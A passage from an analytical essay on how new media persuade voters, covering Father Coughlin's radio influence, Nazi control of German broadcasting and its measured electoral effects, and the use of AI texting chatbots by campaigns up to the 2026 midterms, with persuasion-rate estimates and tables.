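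The 12.1-point increase in listening is the weakest number. Gallup recorded each respondent's state but not the county, so Wang had to use average signals for whole states, and respondents had to remember what they had listened to eighteen months earlier. When Wang applied a similar state-level method to a 1939 poll, a stronger Coughlin signal appeared to cut the share of people who regularly heard news broadcasts by 30 points. One weekly programme can hardly have done that, so the states must have differed in other ways, which may have distorted the 12.1 as well. If the true increase in listening was 20 points, the persuasion rate falls to 17%.

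### Nine million votes promised

Coughlin tested his influence by promising to leave radio if he could not deliver nine million votes for Lemke. Lemke won fewer than one million, about 2% of the total, and on 7 November 1936 Coughlin said goodbye to his listeners. He returned within about three months, saying that this had been the dying wish of his bishop, Michael Gallagher.

If 22 million adults listened regularly, fewer than one in twenty of them voted for Lemke. This is consistent with Wang's finding because most of the votes Coughlin took from Roosevelt went to Landon, who had a chance of winning. Lemke was also missing from the ballot in more than ten states, including New York. In the most Catholic counties, other parties gained 1.4 points for each standard deviation of signal strength, and most of that gain probably went to Lemke. Coughlin could turn some listeners against a president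 they knew, but he persuaded very few to vote for a candidate they had barely heard of.

### The Bund and the war bonds

In the late 1930s Coughlin became openly antisemitic. On 20 November 1938, less than two weeks after Nazi mobs attacked Jews across Germany, he excused Nazism as a defence against communism. According to TIME, the New York station WMCA had warned him of errors in the script, and after the talk its announcer told listeners that Coughlin had made mistakes of fact. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *YMCA [sic] Bars Coughlin Broadcasts, Condemns Inciting Speech* reported that the next Sunday WMCA refused to carry him, but 48 other stations rebroadcast a recording of the talk.

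Wang's dissertation looks for effects of these later broadcasts. Wang used FBI records to list 54 cities that had a branch of the German-American Bund, the main pro-Nazi organisation in the United States, in 1940. Among cities of 10,000 people or more outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 was associated with a 9 percentage point higher chance of having a branch, a large difference given that only about 6% of these cities had one. Cities with stronger signals had been no more likely to host the Friends of New Germany, an earlier pro-Nazi group, in 1934. This makes it less likely that they had always been friendlier to Nazism, and a real effect of the broadcasts more believable.

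Wang also found that people bought 17% less in war bonds per head in 1944 for each standard deviation increase in the strength of Coughlin's signal. This evidence is weaker because bond sales depend heavily on local incomes and business, and there is no earlier sale of the same bonds to serve as a check. In surveys from 1964 to 1992, Wang found slightly cooler feelings towards Jews where Coughlin's signal had been strong, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

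### Off the air, 1939 to 1942

Listeners sent the Federal Communications Commission, the radio regulator, more than a thousand letters for and against Coughlin in 1938 and 1939, according to *Competing Americas* (Roy, 2020). The commission had no power to censor programmes, so the stations decided whether to broadcast him.

On 11 July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters (1939), the stations' trade body, adopted a new code. It told members to provide airtime for controversial questions, share it fairly and never charge for it. The association's main reason was that selling this airtime would hand "a powerful public forum" to whoever had the most money. Candidates and ballot-proposal campaigns could still buy time. A separate clause banned attacks on anyone's race or religion.

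Most of the association's 425 members did not expect the code to bar Coughlin automatically, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *New Radio Code Outlaws Racial, Religious Attacks*. But in October 1939, the month the code took effect, the committee that enforced it ruled that members could not take money from a "spokesman of a controversial public issue". They could honour existing contracts but not renew them. The association expected Coughlin to lose about half of his stations as a result, the agency's *Members of Radio Body Must Ban Coughlin Under Code Ruling* reported. The ruling also barred Walton Cole, a Unitarian minister who had been buying time to answer Coughlin.

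Coughlin was an important customer for radio stations. Broadcasting's *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated* (1939) estimated that he was spending $6,600 a week on some 40 stations. At $343,000 a year, that was about what the Democratic National Committee had spent on radio in the 1932 campaign. Some stations resisted the ruling. The head of a Jesuit university's station in St. Louis told Variety (1939) that it "eliminates free speech on the radio" and that the station would go on carrying him.

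Coughlin's chain shrank as contracts ran out. It had fallen from 60 stations to 45 when the Jewish Telegraphic Agency published *15 Radio Stations Drop Coughlin Talks; More to Cancel by Sept. 1*. His last contracts with member stations were due to end by 1 September 1940. Nearly all those stations planned not to renew, but WJR, where he had started, was an exception. In July 1940 no station in New York City would take the autumn series, and his agent was offering recordings to any station that could not carry him live, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Air Code Gives Coughlin Difficulty in Finding Outlets for Radio Talks* (1940). Coughlin cancelled the 1940–41 season and never returned to the air.

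The Social Security Administration's *Father Charles E. Coughlin* says that Coughlin's church superiors forced him off the air in 1940, but the dates suggest that it confuses the end of his broadcasts with a later order to stop his political work. Bishop Gallagher had protected Coughlin until Gallagher's death early in 1937. On 1 May 1942, about two years after the broadcasts ended, Gallagher's successor, Archbishop Mooney, ordered Coughlin to give up all writing and non-religious activity. Mooney acted after a request from the Roosevelt administration, and threatened to take away Coughlin's authority as a priest. Coughlin closed *Social Justice* and went back to his parish.

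CBS acted alone against Coughlin in 1931, and he responded by building his own chain of stations. In 1939 several hundred stations in the National Association of Broadcasters acted together, and the small stations outside the association could not replace the ones he lost. Forcing him off the air still took most of a year because the association's committee let existing contracts run out.

### Brinkley and Long

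John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who claimed to restore virility by transplanting goat glands, ran the station KFKB and prescribed medicines to listeners over the air. In 1930 the state took away his medical licence and federal regulators refused to renew the station's licence. Brinkley ran for governor that autumn and kept broadcasting while he appealed. He entered too late for the printed ballot, so supporters had to write in his name, and officials threw out thousands of ballots that had it in the wrong form. He still won about 30% of the vote, against 35% for the winner. In 1932 he ran again, by then with a powerful station just across the Mexican border, and lost to Alf Landon, 31% to 35%.

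Brinkley did far better than Lemke. He was asking people to vote for himself, in one state where many listeners had followed him for years. But his popularity as a doctor, his sense of grievance and the Depression also helped him, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the broadcasts.

The same difficulty is worse for Huey Long, governor of Louisiana and then a senator from 1932, because he had patronage, a newspaper and a political machine as well as a gift for radio. He would open a national broadcast by asking listeners to telephone their friends and tell them to tune in, then make small talk for several minutes while they did. From 1934 he promoted his Share Our Wealth plan, which would have capped large fortunes and guaranteed every family an income. A private poll for the Democratic National Committee in 1935 suggested that he might win three to four million votes as a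 third-party candidate. An assassin killed him that September. Gerald L. K. Smith took over the movement and brought it into the Union Party alongside Coughlin's, but together they gave Lemke less than a third of the votes projected for Long alone.

### The demagogues nobody remembers

Estimating how often outsiders with a grievance build a mass following on the radio requires counting everyone who tried. Coughlin, Long and Brinkley are in the history books because they succeeded, so looking only at them makes success seem nearly certain. If only Coughlin and Long won national audiences of millions, the success rate would be 10% if 20 people tried and 1% if 200 did.

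Nobody seems to have counted the demagogues who failed on radio. *Broadcasting*'s coverage of the 1939 code lists other speakers the code might affect, including Cole, the pensions campaigner Francis Townsend and Joseph Rutherford of the Jehovah's Witnesses, but even they were prominent enough to interest a trade magazine. A man who bought half an hour a week in Ohio, attacked the bankers and gave up after three months would not appear. A fair count would have to start from records made before anyone knew who would succeed, such as station logs for a single year, and follow everyone in them.

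The forecast could change depending on which lesser-known cases are included. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who used his own station to attack Catholics and city officials, lost his licence in 1931. The next year he won about a quarter of the vote for the Senate in California, losing to William McAdoo. W. Lee O'Daniel, who advertised flour on Texas radio with a country band, was elected governor in 1938. Whether he belongs in the reference class depends on whether he was a demagogue or merely an entertainer with populist promises. Including him adds a clear election winner from outside politics.

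The same problem affects the persuasion rate. Wang measured it for the most popular political speaker of the period, who broadcast during the Depression and had a priest's authority over part of his audience. The average demagogue on the air was surely less persuasive, so 28% is better used as a high case than a typical one.

### The four measurements

| Measurement | Coughlin | Brinkley |
|---|---|---|
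| Audience at first political use | about 40% of homes (January 1930) | over 40% of homes nationally (autumn 1930) |
| Adoption lag | under a year | none |
| Rule lag | no binding rule; a voluntary code after nearly ten years | between five and six years, as for the parties |
| Effect on opinion | about 2 points off Roosevelt's vote per standard deviation of signal; persuasion rate 28% (plausible range 11 to 46%) | unknown |

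Long is missing from the table because his first political broadcasts, in Louisiana in the 1920s, are hard to date. The rule lags differ because the 1927 Radio Act protected candidates such as Brinkley but did not cover Coughlin, a priest who bought airtime to attack a president. A station that ignored the 1939 code risked only expulsion from the National Association of Broadcasters.

The adoption lags are short partly because of how they are defined. Coughlin had been broadcasting for more than three years and Brinkley for about seven when they turned to politics, and both had regular listeners who trusted them on other subjects. They only had to start talking about politics, while the parties had to learn the medium and find an audience during their campaigns.

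## Radio in Germany: a state monopoly changes hands

When CBS dropped Father Coughlin, he bought time on other stations. A speaker shut out of German radio could not do this, because the state controlled every station. Governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, used this control to keep the Nazis off the air almost completely. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis used it to exclude their opponents.

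### Who decided what went on the air

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) combines a history of German broadcasting with estimates of its effect on votes. According to the paper, the national postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. The companies at first chose their own programmes, mostly music, plays, lectures, weather and sport. Within months a news agency called Dradag was producing all their political news.

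Before the national election of May 1924, Dradag gave 15 minutes each to five parties, from the Social Democrats to the conservative German Nationalists. Only about 16,000 people had paid the fee to listen, but Karl Jarres, the interior minister, was already worried about what uncontrolled political radio could do to the masses. The state took a majority stake in Dradag and required its editors to follow the official position. No candidate got any airtime before the election that December. In the presidential campaign of 1925, Paul von Hindenburg and Wilhelm Marx both spoke on the radio, but the authorities kept the Communist candidate, Ernst Thälmann, off the air.

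Officials disagreed about what radio was for. Hans Bredow of the postal ministry wanted neutral education and entertainment, kept away from day-to-day politics. His main opponent was Kurt Häntzschel of the interior ministry, according to *Im Dienst von Pressefreiheit und Rundfunkordnung*, an article on Häntzschel's career. In 1926 a regulation banned political broadcasts, especially partisan ones. That December the interior minister sent members of parliament guidelines that gave each broadcasting company a supervisory committee for news and talks. The guidelines are listed in the index to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the parliament's records. A chart from the Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, the German broadcasting archive, shows that in 1927 the Silesian company's committee had one member for the national government and two for Prussia, the largest German state.

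The far right also wanted party politics off the radio. In late 1926 a group of members including Albrecht von Graefe and Wilhelm Frick proposed a ban, citing as an example a radio speech by Prussia's Social Democratic premier, Otto Braun. Frick, a Nazi, became Hitler's interior minister in 1933, when that ministry managed the stations.

### Four appearances in ten years

Radio played no part in the 1928 election, in which the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote. The following year the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against the Young Plan, a new schedule for Germany's payments after the First World War. The government campaigned against them on the radio, effectively ending the ban on political broadcasts. Adena and colleagues counted politicians' radio appearances year by year and found a jump in 1929, though an essay by the Frankfurt museum Schirn dates the first political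 programmes to 1928.

In the 1930 campaign every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In the presidential election of spring 1932 only Hindenburg, the sitting president, could use the radio, and he used it against Hitler. That June the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, was courting the Nazis and allowed them three talks, two by Gregor Strasser and one by Joseph Goebbels. Government speakers appeared 16 times in that summer's campaign. By the November election Papen had fallen out with the Nazis, who got no airtime, while he and other members of the government made 17 appearances. In all, Nazi politicians spoke on German radio four times between 1923 and Hitler's appointment as chancellor.

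The Nazi Party rose to prominence without radio, though radio may have helped it later. It won 18.3% of the vote in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, when it became the largest party in parliament.

In the second half of 1932, Papen's government finished nationalising the broadcasting companies and put them under the interior ministry. The minister ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers could defend their policies in supposedly unpolitical speeches.

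Hitler took office on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis' radio campaign for the March election began on 1 February. Hitler, who had never been allowed on the air before, spoke 16 times in five weeks. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all and their coalition partners, the German Nationalists, made 12, while the other parties got none. The Nazis replaced employees they thought unreliable, and by the autumn they had complete control of the stations.

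### How many people could listen

Listeners paid two marks a month, about two hours' wages for a skilled worker, so the postal service had a good count of them. The table's January counts come from *Die Rundfunkwirtschaft in Deutschland* (1938), a report by the Institut für Konjunkturforschung, an economic research institute in Berlin. The household shares from 1929 onwards come from German History in Documents and Images' *Radio Use in Germany, 1929-1941* and date from a few months later in each year than the counts. The earlier shares are estimates that assume the number of households grew as fast before 1929 as afterwards.

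| Year | Registered listeners, 1 January | Share of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 1,580 | almost none |
| 1925 | 549,000 | about 4% |
| 1926 | 1.02 million | about 6% |
| 1927 | 1.38 million | about 9% |
| 1928 | 2.01 million | about 12% |
| 1929 | 2.64 million | 17% |
| 1930 | 3.07 million | 19% |
| 1931 | 3.51 million | 22% |
| 1932 | 3.98 million | 24% |
| 1933 | 4.31 million | 25% |
| 1934 | 5.05 million | 30% |
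| 1935 | 6.14 million | 36% |
| 1936 | 7.19 million | 40% |
| 1937 | 8.17 million | 44% |
| 1938 | 9.09 million | 49% |

When Hitler took office, German radio had reached about the same share of homes as American radio had in 1928. The Nazis raised that share with a cheap "people's receiver", which made up 39% of the sets sold in the 1933–34 season. Adena and colleagues put ownership at 65% of households in 1938, which is almost certainly too high. German History in Documents and Images shows ownership reaching 65% only in 1941, and the Berlin institute counted 53 listeners per 100 households in April 1938.

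### Measuring the effect through the transmitters

Adena and colleagues used election results from about 950 districts in each of the five national elections from May 1928 to March 1933. As in Wang's study of Coughlin, they predicted the signal in each district from the positions and power of the transmitters. Signal strength is a better starting point than radio ownership because people who bought radios differed from those who didn't, for instance in income. Signal strength also affected ownership. In 1930, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with 2.8 more radio subscriptions per 100 households, when the average district had about 19.

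Wang could compare counties whose reception differed only because of hills. Much of Germany is too flat for that, so Adena and colleagues also had to use differences caused by distance to the transmitter. This is a weaker design, because transmitters stood in or near big cities. They therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, religion, occupations, unemployment and votes in 1924, before most Germans could hear a radio.

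The best evidence that they succeeded comes from the changes in what the stations broadcast. In 1928, when radio was apolitical, districts with a strong signal were no more or less likely to vote Nazi than similar districts with a weak one. In 1930, after the government began using radio against the extremists, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where the signal was strong. In March 1933, with the Nazis in charge, it grew faster there. The reversal appears even when the researchers use the 1928 signal map for every election, so new transmitters cannot explain it. A hidden difference between districts with strong and weak signals could explain it only if the effect of that difference on the vote reversed when the programmes changed.

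### What each side gained

Where the signal predicted that 8.2 percentage points more households would have a radio, the Nazi vote rose by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930. Applied to the whole country, this implies that the Nazis would have won 22.3% in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2%. The Social Democrats, the largest party, won 24.5%. The same difference in predicted ownership cut support for the 1929 referendum by about 2 points. The estimated effects on the 1932 presidential election are in the expected direction, but most are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

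In March 1933 the same 8.2-point increase in expected radio ownership added about one point to the Nazis' gains. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 41.0% of the vote instead of 43.9%. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of what the party gained between November 1932 and March 1933. By their figures, five weeks of Nazi radio reversed about 70% of the 4.1-point loss that radio had caused the party in 1930, though they say it undid the work of the previous four years.

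The 1933 estimate is also much less certain than the 1930 one. Its standard error implies a range from slightly below zero to 6 points, compared with 1.5 to 6.7 points for 1930. An earlier version of the study, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013), put the Nazis' gain at only 1.2 points.

Even a gain of 2.9 points could have mattered. The Nazis and the German Nationalists together won just under 52% of the vote, so they would have fallen short of a majority if those voters had gone to parties outside the coalition. But the government was already arresting its opponents, and losing the majority probably would not have stopped Hitler.

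### Two persuasion rates

Adena and colleagues calculate a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the 1930 message against voting for extremists and 9.8% for the Nazis' message in 1933. They suggest that the Nazis did worse because they aimed at poor workers, few of whom had radios, and had only five weeks. It is also easier to put voters off a party than to win them for one, partly because voters who are put off can simply stay at home. Coughlin similarly turned voters against Roosevelt but won few for Lemke.

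Some of the gap also arises because the rate is a share of the people left to convince, and there were fewer of them in 1930. They were then the roughly one third of voters who would otherwise have voted Nazi or Communist, while in 1933 they were the majority who would not otherwise have voted Nazi. Persuading the same number of people therefore produces a much higher rate in 1930.

Both rates are based on four eligible voters listening to each registered set. That looks high, since German households averaged only about 3.6 people, including children, although neighbours and pub customers listened too, especially in villages. If the true number was two and a half, the rates would rise to around 59% and 16%. Government radio talks seem unlikely to have won over more than half of the extremists' potential voters who heard them, so the 4.1 points may also be an overestimate.

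### Violence and the March 1933 election

Radio was only one of the Nazis' advantages in March 1933. Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings, and the government suppressed hostile newspapers. After a fire at the parliament building in late February, a decree suspended most civil liberties and the police arrested Communist leaders. One could object that these advantages, not the broadcasts, produced the Nazi gains.

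Comparing districts with and without radio reception removes any effect that was the same in all of them. Suppose violence and censorship added 8 points to the Nazi vote in every district, and radio added another 3 where people could hear it. The vote would rise by 11 points in districts with radio and by 8 in those without, so the comparison would measure radio's effect as 3 points. This is why the study attributes about three-quarters of the Nazis' gain to other causes.

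The method would fail if the violence was worse where the signal was strong, which is possible because street fighting was common in cities. Adena and colleagues adjusted for city size and, in further checks, for the number of newspapers and cinemas and for Hitler's speeches in 1932, but they had no measure of local violence. One of their tests suggests that any remaining bias runs the other way, since the district characteristics that best predict a strong signal were, if anything, associated with smaller Nazi gains in 1933.

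Comparing districts cannot show what radio would have done without the terror. Broadcasts about a Communist threat may have worked better on listeners who had just read about the fire and the arrests, and no opponent could answer on the air. The 2.9 points therefore apply to an election that was only partly free. The 1930 result is a better guide to radio's effect in a normal campaign, although the government kept two parties off the air in that one too.

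### Party members and denunciations

Radio also seems to have helped the Nazis recruit members. Adena and colleagues studied a sample of party membership cards from 613 districts. In 1932, when the party was shut out of radio, a stronger signal made no clear difference to how many people joined. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where the signal was stronger. The researchers conclude that radio persuaded 58% of those who joined in those months, but their estimate seems to mean that 58% more people joined than would have without radio. In that case, radio accounted for about 37% of new members. In the 2013 version of the paper, they estimated that membership in 1933 would have been 13% lower without radio, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Many people also joined because the party had just won power, and radio may have mainly spread that news.

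For the later 1930s there are no free elections to study, so the researchers turned to three measures of antisemitism in up to 1,391 towns and cities:

- the number of Jews deported from each place before 1942, when deportations became systematic. Most Gestapo cases against Jews up to then began with a denunciation by a local person.
- the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938.
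- attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938.

A radio signal one standard deviation stronger in 1937 was associated with 21% more deportations (the average was 11.7 people per city) and 22% more letters (the average was 1.76). Signal strength made no clear difference to attacks on synagogues. Party officials organised most of those attacks, which left ordinary listeners less to decide.

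### Listeners who already agreed, and listeners who did not

These averages combine cities that differed greatly. During the Black Death of 1348–50, townspeople in many German cities murdered their Jewish neighbours, whom they blamed for the plague. Other cities with Jewish communities had no pogrom. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had found that the cities with medieval pogroms were also more antisemitic six centuries later, so Adena and colleagues used the pogroms as a sign of how receptive a city's people were to Nazi propaganda.

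The propaganda backfired in cities with no medieval pogrom, where a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*. In cities with a pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with more of both. Adena and colleagues describe the effect there as 2.6 to 3.8 times the average, but that multiple seems to describe the gap between the two groups of cities, not the effect in the pogrom cities alone. The terms in their results add up to increases of roughly 14% for deportations and 17% for letters in the pogrom cities, no more than the average for all cities.

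They explain the backfire by what listeners already believed. A person who knows and likes Jewish neighbours and hears on the radio that Jews are plotting against Germany learns that the government lies. Such a listener might then refuse to denounce anyone, or even help to hide someone. The backfire also implies that at least some of the propaganda's effect elsewhere came from changing minds. If it had only signalled that people could attack Jews without punishment, it might have had no effect in tolerant cities, but it would hardly have reduced denunciations there.

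The evidence for a backfire comes from about 300 cities and depends on whether each had a pogrom nearly six hundred years earlier. Only some of them had none. When Adena and colleagues instead measured receptiveness by the far-right vote in 1924, radio usually had no effect in the quarter of cities with the lowest vote and its largest effect in the quarter with the highest. It is therefore safer to expect propaganda to have little effect on people who disagree with it than to turn them against the speaker. Coughlin's larger effect in Catholic counties fits the same pattern.

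### Taking over the owner

In August 1933 Goebbels said that without radio the Nazis could not have managed "to take power or to use it in the ways we have". The claim about taking power is doubtful because Hitler became chancellor before he had ever spoken on the radio. There is more support for the claim about using it, as Nazi broadcasts seem to have won votes and members and prompted denunciations. Still, historians such as Clemens Zimmermann warn that Goebbels had good reason to exaggerate, and the election estimates suggest they are right to be cautious.

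When the Nazis took over the government, they also took over a radio audience of more than four million registered listeners. Coughlin had to build his audience, and the American parties had to buy theirs. Some of the Nazis' gain came from ending the broadcasts against them. The 2.9-point figure compares districts where radio switched from attacking the Nazis to praising them with districts where few people heard either, so it combines the effect of ending hostile broadcasts with the effect of starting favorable ones.

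German radio in effect had a single gatekeeper deciding which political speakers could go on air, whereas American radio had many. This made it easy to keep the Nazis off the air for as long as their opponents held the government. Papen's reforms of 1932 made the system even easier to run from the centre, only months before Hitler took control of it. The owner of a chatbot such as Grok has a similar power to change what it tells every user at once.

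Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech can help the media protect a democracy. The 1930 result supports them, but in Germany the government of the day set the restrictions, and Papen relaxed them as soon as he wanted Nazi support. Restrictions that ministers can suspend at will give little protection against a party that may soon be in government.

### The four measurements

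| Measurement | Weimar governments and parties | Nazis |
|---|---|---|
| Audience at first political use | about 0.1% of homes (May 1924) | about 24% of homes (June 1932) |
| Adoption lag | about five years (1924 to 1929) | about eight months (June 1932 to February 1933) |
| Rule lag | about two and a half years (May 1924 to 1926) | the same |
| Effect on opinion | 4.1 points off the Nazi vote in 1930; persuasion rate 36.8% | 2.9 points added to the Nazi vote in March 1933; persuasion rate 9.8% |

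Neither adoption lag measures how long politicians took to learn to use radio. The first lag was mostly due to the ban on political broadcasts, and the Nazis' lag ended two days after Hitler took office. The date of the Nazis' first broadcast is slightly uncertain, because three of their four early broadcasts were in June 1932 and Adena and colleagues do not date the other.

The rule lag was less than half as long as the American one, probably because the German state already controlled the stations and could issue guidelines without passing a law over the objections of private owners. But the German rule lasted only about three years before the government broke it. The American equal-opportunity rule of 1927 applied to stations the government did not own, and neither party could drop it simply by winning an election.

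## Campaign chatbots from 2023 to the 2026 midterms

In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, a candidate for Congress was using a chatbot to call voters. About the same amount of time passed between KDKA's first radio broadcast and Harding's speech from Long Island. By the 2026 midterms, at least dozens of American campaigns were using bots, mostly to send text messages.

### The first trials

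The candidate was Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running in Pennsylvania's 10th district. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley, the campaign's AI caller, had made thousands of calls by the middle of the month. Campaigns had long used robocalls, which play a recording, but Ashley could respond to what voters said. Its developers said no campaign anywhere had used interactive AI calls before. A wire story in the Atoll Times described Daniels as an underdog who could now hold many more conversations, in more than 20 languages. Daniels lost the Democratic primary the following April.

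One of Ashley's developers, Ilya Mouzykantskii, expected to be making tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023 and said the technology was coming for the 2024 election "in a very big way", according to The Nation (2024). Sanders and Schneier (2023), in *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, also told readers to "bank on" chatbots texting voters during the 2024 campaign. Both forecasts were too early. The fact-checking site PolitiFact later called 2024 "not the AI election", though its main concern was fake images and recordings. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, still found that American campaigns were mostly using AI to mass-produce emails and texts, collect data on voters or stage stunts.

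Regulation may have held back interactive AI calls. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged calls that played New Hampshire voters a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice telling them to skip the Democratic primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. The ruling covered interactive AI callers as well as recordings.

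The most successful early experiment was in Japan. In 2024 Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, put an AI avatar on YouTube that answered 8,600 questions in a seventeen-day livestream, about one every three minutes. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates, then founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of parliament in 2025. Tokyo has more than 11 million voters, so even if every question came from a different voter, the avatar answered fewer than one in a thousand of them. Anno probably won more votes through publicity about the avatar, and through people watching it answer others, than through the conversations themselves.

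Some American candidates have used avatars more as props. In Virginia in 2024 and 2025, candidates debated AI stand-ins for opponents who had refused to appear, much as Senator Vandenberg debated recordings of Roosevelt in 1936.

### How a texting campaign works

Texting was a standard campaign tool before campaigns adopted chatbots. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, traces its growth to 2020, when candidates were struggling to reach voters in person and fewer people had landlines. Campaigns now use AI to hold conversations with voters by text.

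A campaign first gives the supplier its material. Convos, a texting company originally called PubSent, takes in the candidate's biography, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The company calls this training an AI agent. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement more exactly. The supplier loads a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, with approved material and gives it instructions on how to engage voters. These standing instructions, which voters normally do not see, are called a system prompt.

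The campaign then sends an opening text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that a person writes and sends it in almost all cases, though Campaigns & Elections describes the Convos agent as sending the first texts. Convos recommends one sentence, an introduction and a question, instead of the long political texts of the past. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used Convos to ask voters whether they had questions about Taylor's record. The text continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

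If the voter replies, the bot takes over. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, says the bot answers within 30 seconds in any language. Some products write as though the candidate were typing. In June 2026 the texting company Subtext announced one that answers in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive or complicated conversations to staff. Subtext also said the product needs no "manual oversight". Both claims can be true only if the software reliably recognises the conversations it should not handle.

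Finally, the supplier Convos tells campaigns which questions, worries and frustrations voters raise most often, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, and campaigns can use the answers to shape later messages. The Republicans' Minute Men of 1928 could not learn from their broadcasts which part of the script had annoyed farmers, but a texting bot collects that information even from voters it fails to persuade. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that data gathered in this election will help target future ads at very specific audiences.

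### From texts sent to conversations held

Nearly all the figures for texting bots come from the companies that sell them. Convos says it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had reached about half that target. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the rival supplier Vector Political, told Javaid in July that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

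Vector also reports that about 5 to 10% of people reply, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Together, those rates put 0.5 to 2% of recipients in a long conversation. The reply rate was lower in the Wisconsin campaign, run by a group called Defend Our Courts. It texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. The table applies both reply rates to 100,000 recipients. Nobody reported how many Wisconsin conversations were long, so the last figure in the Wisconsin column uses Vector's 10 to 20%.

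| Step | At Vector's rates | At the Wisconsin reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| People texted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who reply | 5,000 to 10,000 | about 900 |
| People who exchange ten or more texts | 500 to 2,000 | about 90 to 180 |

The lower reply rate is better for forecasting. Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77% as nearly five times the industry standard, which puts the standard at about 1%. Vector's totals are ambiguous. Its 20,000 to 30,000 conversations are about 1% of the texts it sent. If Santalucia was counting only long conversations, that total fits Vector's stated rates. If the total includes every exchange, Vector's reply rate per text is about the same as Wisconsin's. Vector may also have texted many people several times, which would lower the rate per text but not per person.

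Even the 0.9% may overstate interest in the bot. KSL reports the same 10,000 as conversations, so the count may include people who replied only to complain. Chen and colleagues' advertisements, which offered people a dollar, drew the same share into a conversation.

With so few replies, the bot could hardly have decided the Wisconsin race, which Taylor won by a wide margin. If each of the 10,000 conversations raised support for Taylor by 5 percentage points, the bot gained about 500 votes. But if the texts put off one in 2,000 of the people who did not reply, Taylor lost more than 500. A backlash that small is possible. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day, told Javaid they were "super, super annoying".

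The main attraction for campaigns is cost. Sanders and Schneier guessed that a canvasser might visit 50 homes in two hours to find one voter willing to talk. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would take 20,000 hours, or about 170 people working full time for three weeks. The Wisconsin bot held that many in less than three weeks, though the comparison overstates its advantage because a texted question is a much more limited exchange than a doorstep conversation. CBS News reports that bots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, but Vector held 20,000 to 30,000 in half a year, so the limit is how many voters want to talk.

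### Republicans, Democrats and AI

By most accounts, Republicans adopted AI faster. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) in which 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democrats. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding and data analysis. After the election, most of nearly a dozen strategists from both parties told National Journal, for *The AI arms race that could define 2028*, that Republicans had moved earlier. Several Democrats said their side had been more judicious.

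Wilson attributes the gap to the two main political arguments about AI, over its environmental footprint and its effect on jobs and unions, both of which trouble Democrats more. Santalucia says Democratic campaigns are more hesitant about new technology. Money does not seem to explain the gap. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, on Schneier on Security, reports that Startup Caucus, a Republican-aligned investor, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. It also describes a longstanding gap between the parties' fundraising platforms.

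The evidence of a Republican lead is much weaker for bots that talk to voters. The slides from AAPC (2026) list eight uses of AI that consultants found most valuable, none of which is holding conversations. The top two were drafting internal documents and summarising research. Only 20% chose writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals, down from 26% a year earlier. A consultant who uses AI every day may therefore never have used a bot to talk to voters.

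Most of the best-documented bots worked for Democrats or their allies. Daniels was a Democrat, and Defend Our Courts supports judges aligned with the party. Republican campaigns may be running more bots than Democrats without telling reporters, but a forecaster should be only moderately confident that Republicans lead in texting. An early lead may not last. Republicans outspent Democrats on radio by three to one in 1924, but Democrats were spending more by 1928.

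### Long shots and silent clients

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran against the Republican congressman Riley Moore in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not want. He still decided to use chatbots to text voters because he hoped they would make people feel listened to. He said this was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign.

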